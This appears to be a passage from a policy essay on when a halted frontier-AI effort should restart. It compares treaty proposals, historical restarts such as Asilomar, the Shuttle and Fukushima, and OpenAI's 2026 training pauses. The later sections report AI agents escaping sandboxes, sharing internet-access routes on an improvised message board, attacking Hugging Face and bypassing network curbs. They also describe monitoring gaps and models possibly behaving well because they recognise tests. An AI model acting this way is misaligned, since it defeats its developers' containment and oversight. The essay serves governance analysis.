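Finke's recommendation combines several of the seven kinds. The agreement would end after five years. During that time the signatories would set up an organisation to propose relaxation conditions and later to judge whether anyone had met them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The signatories would have to accept them, since Finke expects some governments to want stricter conditions than others and doesn't want the organisation to impose its own view. If the signatories hadn't settled on conditions after five years, they could agree to extend the agreement by two more years or to terminate it. After extraordinary events, any signatory could withdraw with four months' notice. Finke includes the withdrawal clause mainly because someone outside the agreement might be able to develop frontier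 AI, and would leave it out if no such outsider existed.

Finke doesn't say what happens if the signatories can agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. Since the agreement is meant to end after five years, it would presumably lapse. If so, a government that wants to resume without conditions can get its way by rejecting every proposal and refusing the extension. Governments that want strict conditions would know this, and might accept weak ones to avoid having none. The fallback would be a fixed time limit, which Finke grades low on the test he ranks first.

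Deadlock is quite likely if everyone has to agree. If NATO's 32 members and China each independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a set of conditions, the chance that all 33 would accept would be about 18 per cent. Governments influence each other, so the real figure would probably be higher. Finke mentions a variation in which only a designated group of signatories has to agree. If that group were the United States and China, the same calculation would give about 90 per cent, but the other signatories would have no say over a risk they share.

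Whichever country expected to win the race if the agreement lapsed would have the most to gain from deadlock. Today that would probably be the United States. After five years under a compute limit, China might have caught up and have the same incentive. AI companies in both countries would have that incentive the whole time.

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues has the opposite default. It has no end date, so the limits stay in place if the parties deadlock, and its notice period for withdrawal is three times as long as the one Finke recommends. Scher and colleagues prefer to plan for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, and leaders can still shorten the halt if alignment turns out to be easy. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough.

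Perhaps Finke should drop the expiry date and rely on his withdrawal clause to protect sovereignty. A government that disliked the limits could still leave, but it would have to do so openly and give a reason. Letting the agreement expire would harm a government's reputation much less, and in Finke's scenario concern for reputation is nearly all that keeps governments in the agreement.

An indefinite agreement also has problems. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. Other risks are that a hidden project eventually succeeds, and that chips and algorithms improve until someone can train a dangerous AI on hardware that no inspector would notice. He concludes that the parties should achieve what they want from a deal within a decade or two. One compromise, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is for the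 signatories to meet after five years and decide by majority how long to continue. The limits could not lapse through inaction. Great powers may refuse to let a majority bind them on something this important, but they would keep the right to withdraw.

The same difficulty arises in national regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework that would make companies submit new models for evaluation by CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI. CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluation missed a deadline, so a company could benefit from slowing down its own evaluation. The Institute concluded that the requirement would constrain companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

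### Four possible judges

Whoever judges a restart will need a rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. This rule, the burden of proof, could easily matter more than who the judge is. Suppose the signatories are willing to accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the best evidence puts the chance somewhere between 0.1 and 10 per cent. The restart is blocked if its supporters have to show that the chance is below 1 per cent, but allowed if its opponents have to show that it is above 1 per cent. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *New AI safety treaty paper out* places the burden on those who want a halt, since safety institutes must first find the risk unacceptable.

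One option is to require the signatories to get approval from a council of experts before they raise the limit. Those who want the restart would then have to justify it. A majority of the council could block it, or any single member could if approval had to be unanimous. Finke suggests that the council might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. As printed, his rule would terminate the agreement if the risk were substantially lower with it in place. That must be a slip, since the agreement would then be reducing the risk as intended. The sensible rule is to terminate the agreement when keeping it no longer lowers the risk by much.

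Even with the rule corrected, a government might worry more about unemployment than the council does, or be willing to accept more risk. Finke expects governments to see deferring to the council as a loss of sovereignty and to be less willing to sign, so he also considers giving the council narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a list of named problems. This would leave less room for bias, though someone would have to choose the list. The main opportunity for bias is in appointments. If each government picked its own experts, the council might just repeat the governments' positions in technical language.

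The signatories could instead vote themselves. If the vote has to be unanimous, supporters of a restart need every signatory's consent to raise the limit in an indefinite agreement, while opponents need it to extend an expiring one. Governments could be biased because the decision affects their own companies and military position. But they are answerable to at least some of the people who would bear the risk, and a panel of scientists is not. Under Finke's recommendation, governments would approve the conditions first, and the new organisation would later judge whether anyone had met them. This makes it harder to adjust the standard once people know the results.

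*AI 2040: Plan A* relies on national regulators who can inspect one another. Alexander, who contributed some of its text, explains that American and Chinese auditors would visit each other's licensed data centres and chip factories. The two countries would jointly raise a ceiling on AI capabilities. Each side could also destroy much of the other's computing power, but doing so would mean losing its own. The plan calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

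The inspections would show each government what the other was doing, but would not give them a way to settle disagreements about it. This is the main complaint in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a LessWrong critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040*. As an example, the critique reproduces a scene from the plan about AI systems that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the practice and Chinese regulators think it is fine. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The scene was meant to show a good outcome, since the plan is a recommendation and not a prediction.

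Both governments have to raise the ceiling together, so either can effectively veto an increase. For particular training methods, the burden falls instead on those who want a ban. According to the critique, a method becomes prohibited if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, agree that it is unsafe. Regulators may be lenient with domestic companies and suspicious of foreign ones. Mutual inspection should reduce the leniency, since an American auditor has no reason to want a Chinese company to succeed, but it does nothing to reduce the suspicion.

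The critique also doubts that threats to destroy compute would be credible. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in flight, but warning of an AI takeover might come from experts known for disagreeing. A government could also use the threat for unrelated reasons, such as crippling a rival whose economy depends more on AI. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better proposal. He or she added that even a loose arrangement with transparency would be a significant improvement on the status quo. That is a reasonable defence of the plan as a whole, but Chinese and American officials still wouldn't know how the other side would decide whether to raise the ceiling.

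*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out most clearly who would decide. It considers a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of human-level AI in a single project. It proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. At set checkpoints, the project would have to present a safety case before it could continue, so the burden of proof would fall on the developers, and the board could veto further work. A separate team, independent of the people managing the risks, would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

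This would work well for a project with no serious competitor. But Hastings-Woodhouse expects the government's goal to be reaching advanced AI before its adversaries, and a board inside such a project would feel that pressure at every checkpoint. She urges the leadership to remain willing to give up the race if the evidence shows it can't be run safely. Foreign governments would have no seat on the board and little reason to trust its verdict. A global project could use the same design with international members, but the signatories would have to agree on whom to appoint.

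### Judgment under pressure

All four arrangements leave the final decision to people. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay drafted by its author with the help of AI systems, raises this as an objection to *AI 2040: Plan A*. Inspectors may find computing activity they can't account for, and someone must decide whether it is a bookkeeping error or a secret project. Someone must also judge whether a safety case is sound or merely reflects what its writers wanted to believe. The threat of losing its computers may deter a government from cheating deliberately, but it can't stop an official from interpreting ambiguous evidence in the most convenient way. The essay finds support in the plan's own appendix on possible failures, which describes regulators who defer too much to companies and decision-makers who underestimate risks because they are biased toward their own success.

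The author's remedy is a code of conduct that commits decision-makers to telling the truth, taking responsibility and repairing harm. But an official who has already talked himself into a convenient reading will probably believe he is telling the truth, so the code may not constrain him.

Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, has made a related criticism: he thinks Plan A would let a small elite decide which research to permit. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that companies would have to publish their research, so anyone could inspect the evidence behind a ban and check the regulators' work. It adds that the plan gives people about ten more years to learn from mistakes. Publication would make it much harder to hide a finding, and outside scientists with no stake in the decision might notice evidence that an official had dismissed. It would help less when the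 evidence is ambiguous, because the public can be as divided as the regulators. In the plan's scene about AI systems that keep learning, the argument is public, and the presidents still have to settle it by bargaining.

An agreement could relieve some of the pressure by specifying in advance what happens in doubtful cases. For example, if inspectors found unexplained computing activity and the country responsible couldn't account for it within 30 days, the limit would stay where it was until the country did so. An official who wanted to raise the limit would need a good explanation for the activity, and couldn't just argue that nobody had proved a violation. Somebody would still have to judge whether the explanation was good enough.

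## What did other fields require before halted work resumed?

The treaties that Finke surveyed offer little guidance on how to judge a restart, but scientists and engineers have more experience with this. Official records show the conditions, and whether anyone met them, in four cases: genetic engineering in the 1970s, American funding for research on dangerous viruses, the Space Shuttle after the Columbia accident, and Japan's nuclear reactors after Fukushima.

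### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have assembled from different organisms, for example by putting a piece of a virus into a bacterium. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter asking scientists to voluntarily stop some such experiments. No accident had prompted the request, but the committee worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease, and nobody could estimate how likely this was.

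The committee also wanted an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). About 140 people, most of them biologists, had to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed that most of the work should proceed, provided that each experiment's containment matched its estimated risk (Berg and colleagues, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1975).

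Containment had four levels. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at work. At the highest, air locks isolated the laboratory and everyone showered on the way out. For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria that could not easily multiply outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

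Some of these rules were relaxation conditions in Finke's sense. For example, researchers working with purified DNA from viruses that do not cause cancer had to use moderate-risk laboratories until safer bacteria became available. After that, they could use low-risk ones. This condition is much more precise than "justified confidence" because it specifies both the development that matters and the limit it loosens.

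However, the participants agreed to resume work before they understood the danger. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that scientists knew little about whether laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying DNA from higher organisms could infect those organisms. They wanted protection to be strictest at first and to change as knowledge improved. Barnett and Scher would not accept restarting AI research on those terms.

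The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. They were modeled on the Asilomar rules, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the hazards were smaller than feared, and later exempted most routine experiments. Revised versions have remained in force since. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes red tape for low-risk research.

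No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research, but that is weak evidence that the participants at Asilomar judged well. If the hazard was always small, almost any conditions would have worked. Many of those judging the risk also wanted to do the experiments.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how a pandemic might start. According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, a series of safety incidents at federal laboratories made officials reconsider whether the benefits justified the risks. The U.S. Government (2014) announced on 17 October that it would release no new money for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.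 The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy on such research. First, a federal advisory board on biosecurity would draft recommendations, and the National Research Council would hold a conference to discuss them. Officials allowed six months for these steps and three more for writing the policy.

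The US pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted more than three years. NIH commissioned a study of the research's risks and benefits from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, which completed it in 2016. The government published guidance on reviewing such research in January 2017, and the pause ended that December, when the health department adopted a framework based on that guidance. The framework required the department to review each risky proposal before funding it.

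Anyone could verify whether the government had adopted a policy, but even a weak policy would have met the condition. Finke proposes a similar arrangement, in which a body would have five years to settle an agreement's conditions. That may be optimistic for AI, since the American process took more than three times as long as scheduled, even though it covered a much narrower subject and involved only one government.

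The 2017 framework did not last. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". The order affected 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The covid pandemic had strengthened fears of a laboratory escape, although people still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. The government therefore tightened the rules without any agreed finding that the 2017 framework had failed.

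The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including making a pathogen more transmissible and recreating an extinct one, if they could have serious consequences for society. An independent body would review doubtful cases and advise the funding agency. The suspension ends once agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. These conditions are again administrative, and neither requires anyone to find that the research has become safer.

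NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed in July that flagged projects remained paused, and 虎嗅网 reported in September that the suspension would continue. It is unclear when the guidance is due, because one section of the U.S. Government policy allows 120 days, which ended on 17 November 2026, and another allows 180, which end on 16 January 2027. After the suspension lifts, the review body must still consider projects before they can resume.

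Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter regulation, said the policy could prove either too lenient or too strict, according to the 虎嗅网 article, first published in the Chinese outlet 科技导报. That depends largely on what counts as a serious consequence. Researchers first assess their own work, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they report no problem. Specialists warned in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. A permanently strict rule therefore also has risks if the halted work would have protected people.

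### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, insulating foam from the external fuel tank had knocked a hole in the wing, and hot gas entered through it during re-entry. NASA grounded the fleet. Seven months after the accident, the investigation board published 29 recommendations and marked 15 for completion before the next flight. Sean O'Keefe, then NASA's administrator, promised to carry them out exactly as written, according to Spaceflight Now.

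NASA also appointed an outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, led by two former astronauts, to check its progress. The group's *Executive Summary* (2005) concluded that NASA had fully met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations. But the tank still shed debris that could cripple the orbiter, the winged part of the Shuttle that carried the crew. NASA had strengthened the orbiter only to a limited extent, having abandoned its long-term plan when the President decided to retire the fleet by 2010. The crew also had no dependable way to repair damage in orbit.

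The panel's finding about debris depended on how it read the recommendation. The board had told NASA to start an aggressive programme to eliminate all debris, and NASA had arguably done that. But the panel considered the recommendation's purpose and found that debris would still fall. It also noted that the tank engineers had met NASA's debris limits, but that these limits did not match what the orbiter could survive. An AI developer could likewise stay within every threshold in an agreement and still build something dangerous if the thresholds were wrong.

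The panel could not stop a launch. It declined to judge whether the next flight would be safe and insisted that only NASA could decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Spaceflight Now reported that NASA's senior managers accepted the risk even though engineers could not precisely characterise the threat from ice falling off the tank.

Discovery launched on 26 July 2005, almost two and a half years after the accident. A large piece of foam came off the tank during ascent and missed the orbiter. NASA grounded the fleet again while Discovery was still in orbit. The crew landed safely, but NASA did not launch another Shuttle for nearly a year. When the panel delivered its full report in August, some members criticised NASA's preparations, according to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*. The fleet flew from 2006 until its retirement in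 2011 without losing another crew.

NASA noticed the problem quickly because it had added cameras to the tank as part of its return-to-flight work. It had met the recommendations about watching for debris, though not the one about stopping it. An AI agreement could likewise require good monitoring as well as evidence of safety, in case the evidence turned out to be wrong.

### Japan's reactors

In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami then disabled the plant's own power supply. Without power for cooling, reactor cores melted. Japan's other reactors went offline over the next 14 months. The government allowed two reactors at the Ohi plant to restart in the summer of 2012, before the new safety standards existed. That September, it established an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, to write those standards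 and approve later restarts.

The standards took effect on 8 July 2013 and responded directly to the accident. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Enforcement of the New Regulatory Requirements for Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2013), each plant must prepare for a tsunami larger than any on record and have batteries that last 24 hours, up from 30 minutes under the old rules. The standards also apply to existing reactors, which the regulator previously had no legal power to hold to new requirements.

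One rule puts the burden of proof on reactor operators, who may not site their most important buildings on top of an active geological fault. A fault counts as active unless someone can rule out that it has moved in roughly the last 120,000 to 130,000 years, so the reactor stays shut if the evidence is inconclusive.

Japan's nuclear regulator admitted that it had written the standards under "strict time constraints". Claims Journal's *Japan Formally OKs New Nuclear Safety Requirements* (2013) reported complaints that the process was too hasty, at a time when all but two of the country's 50 reactors were offline. According to the article, inspections were expected to take several months and plants to reopen by early 2014. But the first reactor to pass, Sendai 1, did not start until August 2015, according to a later report from the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

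Japan's nuclear regulator considers each reactor separately, and its approval is not always enough for a restart. Operators must also brief the local governments affected, according to Power Magazine's *Japan Adopts Nuclear Safety Standards, Readies to Screen Reactors for Restart*. Tokai-2 received approval in September 2018 but was still offline in July 2025, according to *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2025), a table compiled by the industry association JAIF. Hokkaido EPCO applied for approval of Tomari 3 in July 2013 and hopes to restart it in 2027. Japan Energy Hub's *Hokkaido EPCO’s Tomari 3 approved under new rules* reports that the reactor still needs local consent and faces a lawsuit. By April 2026, JAIF counted 15 restarted reactors.

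In November 2024 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart, because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it. The operator had earlier rewritten data from boreholes at the site, which the authority considered serious enough to have affected its work. An applicant for restart has a motive to make the evidence look more favorable, so whoever decides based on the applicant's documents needs a way to check them.

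The regulator has been more flexible about timing. It originally gave operators five years from July 2013 to install some of the safeguards, such as emergency control rooms. By 2026, the five years for antiterrorism facilities began only when the regulator approved a plant's construction plan. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline* (2026), the regulator has now approved a plan to start the five years when a reactor begins operating. Each change may have been reasonable, but together they show how a condition that operators can meet after the restart tends to be postponed.

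### How the restarts compare

| Case | When people wrote the conditions | Who judged | Was the restart staged? | Did people understand the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Seven months into the pause, as scientists were deciding whether to resume | The scientists, then their main funder | Yes, by level of risk | There had been no accident, and the hazard was unknown |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | During the pause, with researchers waiting for funding | The government that funded the work | Yes, by project | Yes for the laboratory incidents, but experts disputed the wider risk |
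| Space Shuttle | Seven months after the accident, and long before the launch | NASA, after an outside panel's assessment | Partly, with two test flights | Yes |
| Japan's reactors | After two reactors had restarted and while the rest stood idle | An independent regulator | Yes, by reactor | Yes |

The Shuttle board set its conditions well before the launch decision and had no flights of its own to protect. NASA therefore could not hide that it had not met three of them, but it flew anyway. Finke proposes that governments approve conditions first and have an organisation judge later whether they have been met. This would make unmet conditions just as hard to hide under an AI agreement, but research could still restart if governments could ignore an unfavourable verdict.

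Japan's nuclear regulator wrote its conditions late and in a hurry, yet enforced them more strictly than NASA did, probably because it had the power to refuse a restart. It could keep the Tsuruga 2 reactor shut, while the Shuttle panel could only publish its opinion. Without the power to refuse, the panel's independence achieved little. There was a case for leaving the decision to NASA, which knew more about the vehicle and answered to the elected government, but NASA was also under pressure to supply a space station before the Shuttle's approaching retirement date, and the panel was not.

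Staging helped most when an early step could reveal a mistake without doing much harm. A biologist who found that a weakened bacterium survived outdoors could return to stricter containment before anyone attempted a riskier experiment. Discovery's flight also revealed a mistake, but it put the seven people aboard at risk. For AI, raising a compute limit slightly is a useful test only if the people running it could still contain the resulting system if their estimate was wrong.

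Knowing what caused an accident was not enough to make a restart safe. NASA knew how foam had destroyed Columbia but still could not stop foam from falling. After Fukushima, by contrast, Japanese engineers could protect against flooding by building higher seawalls and adding generators. AI research today seems closer to recombinant DNA research in 1975, when biologists were trying to set precautions against a hazard that nobody had measured. They resumed their work anyway, and the decision turned out well, though perhaps by luck.

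### Where the comparison with AI fails

In these cases, the hazard stayed the same whether or not anyone was checking it. Foam falls whether or not a camera is recording, and a virus is just as dangerous during a safety inspection. People altered the records at Tsuruga, but the geological fault was unchanged, and inspectors could ask for more evidence from the ground. An AI system, however, might behave well because it recognises a test, and repeating the test would then produce the same false reassurance.

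Society could also survive most of these errors and study them. Columbia's loss killed its crew, but investigators recovered the wreckage and spent months working out what had happened. The Asilomar participants could start with strict rules and relax them with experience, because a minor escape would probably have taught them something and left them able to respond. Gain-of-function research comes closest to an exception, since an escaped pandemic virus could kill millions of people and nobody could recall it, but the survivors could still investigate and change the rules. After a permanent loss of control over AI, people might understand their mistake but be unable to do anything about it.

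Another difference is that the reactors and Shuttles that restarted were the same machines as before, with better defences. Frontier AI research would restart to build systems more capable than any built before the pause. Much of the evidence from before the pause would therefore concern weaker systems. Raising a compute limit in small steps would make each new system more like the last one and the old evidence more relevant, but this would help only if the danger grows about as gradually as compute.

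## What did AI companies require before they resumed training in 2026?

OpenAI stopped and resumed parts of its frontier training twice between July and October 2026, after its AI agents got past its security controls. Most of its requirements for resuming concerned containment. It isolated its models more strictly from the internet, repaired the weaknesses the agents had used, monitored the models more closely and tested its defences by attacking them. OpenAI both set these requirements and judged whether it had met them, whereas Japan's reactor operators had to convince a regulator before restarting.

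### The summer pauses

The first pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's August account, before the attack its agents had found ways to reach the internet and were sharing them on an improvised message board. By 4 July their activity had caused an outage. The security team blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected server. The cybersecurity tests then resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face came within days. OpenAI had repaired the faults it knew about, but seems not to have understood what the message board meant for containment.

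In its first public response, OpenAI announced strict controls on its infrastructure while it repaired the vulnerabilities, and accepted that research would slow. It gave a much fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then it had completed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for desired behaviour) on its latest models intended for release.

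Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each workload separately and let it resume once it met the new controls, giving priority to safety and alignment work. Many workloads were still waiting on 18 August.

The controls included stronger sandboxes (closed computing environments for running untrusted code) and more barriers between risky workloads and the internet. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring with detectors that read a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. This monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Like the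 Japanese rule on geological faults, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer so that it could first use smaller runs and evaluations to assess how the models behaved, test the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It did not specify how much evidence would be enough. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, after the company had introduced new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

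The other reason for caution was Astra, OpenAI's next model, which could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the delay may be the first public example of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

OpenAI reported some evidence of better alignment. It built a test in which a model faced very hard or impossible hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 per cent of tests when it ran without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI presented this result in support of releasing Astra. The run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI did not report what the smaller runs had shown about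 those versions. A model might also behave well in such a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

### The September pause

The incident behind the next pause probably happened on 20 September. OpenAI's own incident report gives that date, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). ANI reported that OpenAI later wrote that it had resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September too. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, probably in error.

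The incident was small. An agent in a training run had to identify the writer of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, monitors detected this about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer began examining it three minutes after that. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours later.

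The model reached the live internet on 20 September, 23 days after the August restart. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that this was impossible and that monitors would detect it if it happened. The first assumption was false, so OpenAI had resumed with a containment system that did not work as it believed. The monitors did detect the failure on 20 September, but OpenAI found other cases in which they had underrated the severity of an event. If the September alert was among the most serious kind, the 30-minute rule should have ended the run about two hours sooner. Still, the failure was noticed and the agent seems to have done little damage, which is roughly what a cautious restart should achieve when something goes wrong.

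OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This time it stated its conditions in advance. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap, then do more red-teaming (adversarial testing of its own defences). It also promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

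OpenAI was stricter with the model from the incident and would not resume training it. The training had correctly penalised the behaviour, but the penalty had evidently not been enough to prevent it. Mediafax reported that OpenAI planned to start a new run instead, with additional alignment measures and tests.

The red-teaming condition required OpenAI to conduct tests but did not require any particular result. OpenAI set its strongest models to attack the research environment, and they escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses the tests exposed, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down runs. It also moved training into an offline environment, which it described in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

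According to ANI, OpenAI said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. There could still be a difficult way, which a more capable agent might find.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training 22 days earlier. The public had learned of the pause around 25 September, less than a week before training resumed. The delay in announcing the restart matters little if a company is pausing only to repair its own systems. But a rival that had agreed to hold back for as long as OpenAI did would have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI restarted.

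### Which conditions did OpenAI announce in advance?

| Restart | Announced beforehand | Described only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, after two weeks | Strict controls while OpenAI repaired vulnerabilities | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and red-teaming of research environments |
| Largest planned run, 28 August | Smaller runs and evaluations to assess behaviour, test safeguards and gather evidence of alignment | The statement that new safety and security requirements were in place |
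| Most capable models, 1 October | Confirmation that the gap was closed, more red-teaming, additional safeguards | An offline environment, repairs to newly found weaknesses, better monitoring and shutdown systems |

The conditions that OpenAI announced beforehand became more specific between July and September, though none included a measurable threshold. The measures it described after restarting were more concrete but less useful as conditions, because a company that lists its requirements after the fact can leave out whatever proved too difficult. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but an outsider could not tell if it had. The Columbia investigators avoided this problem by publishing their recommendations long before the next shuttle launch.

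Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run for at least six weeks and until its alignment and security reached a higher standard. Outsiders can check whether six weeks have passed, but Anthropic has not published a measure for the standard, so only Anthropic can decide whether it has been met.

### The outside review

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, examined OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company. Each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and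 Redwood had not verified the fixes.

The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, so their findings do not show that the October restart was unsafe. But two outsiders found these weaknesses in three weeks, and OpenAI had either missed them or not fixed them. That is a reason to want someone to verify the repairs.

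The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it removed. AI companies understandably worry that an evaluator who knows their secrets might later work for a rival. But the Space Shuttle panel could publish its findings, and METR and Redwood expect future reviews to be more transparent.

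### Promises in company frameworks

Companies also make standing promises about when they would stop. In September, OpenAI wrote that it would respond to an unacceptable safety risk with measures that could include slowing or stopping work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Work could presumably resume once the safeguards were sufficient, but under the promise, OpenAI decides when that is.

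Most such promises appear in safety frameworks, which are AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their ideal framework would contain something close to a restart condition. The company would set a measurable level of risk and a matching level of protection, and would pause if the risk reached its level before the protection did. For example, once a model could escape from an ordinary sandbox, training might have to wait until monitors caught 99 per cent of escape attempts in tests.

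The actual frameworks fell far short of this ideal. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. A company could have scored 54 per cent by adopting the best practice from each of its peers.

Some of the weakest parts matter directly for a restart. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Without such a limit, nobody can tell when risk has fallen far enough to resume work. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, so a company might restart because a rival had never stopped, even though its own model was no safer than before.

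Stelling and colleagues graded what the companies had written, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI did pause in 2026, which it said set its research back greatly, and a company can be more careful than a vague promise requires. Vague wording may be sensible while the technology is so uncertain, but it makes a promise easy to abandon. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

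The law may also encourage companies to be vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised to wait for a 99 per cent detection rate could be fined for resuming at 98 per cent. It would run less risk by promising only to "consider" pausing, because that promise is hard to break. A legislature that wanted clear restart conditions would probably have to require them directly.

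### What short pauses can achieve

The 2026 pauses show that a company can stop important training and restart it within weeks, which is some evidence that frontier development can be interrupted. But none of them halted all of OpenAI's research. The broadest, in September, covered only the most capable models and lasted 11 days. It provides little evidence about whether a company could stop for five years, or whether its rivals would stop too.

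The record on safety is mixed. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests in early July, its largest run in August and its frontier training in October. A new breach of containment followed the first two restarts within a month. Three restarts are too few to establish a pattern. OpenAI was also watching more closely after each one, so it would have noticed incidents it might previously have missed.

All the restarts depended mainly on whether OpenAI could contain and monitor the models it already had or was about to train. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* again described a combination of sandboxes, alignment tests and monitoring. These requirements are reasonable for a model like Astra, but the evidence behind them may not hold for stronger models. The agents that tested the defences before the October restart were OpenAI's strongest at the time, but OpenAI resumed training to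 build stronger ones, which might find ways around the defences that the testers had missed.

OpenAI plans to let its defences improve along with its models. It wrote in August that it expected models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. People would then rely on one AI system to contain another, and would need to know when the first was trustworthy enough to do this. None of the conditions OpenAI announced for its restarts addressed how they would know.

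## What would a plan for the transition have to settle?

A plan for the move to superhuman AI cannot leave open when people may trust one AI system to guard another, because developers expect to hand more and more of their work to AI systems along the way. It has to settle at least seven things:

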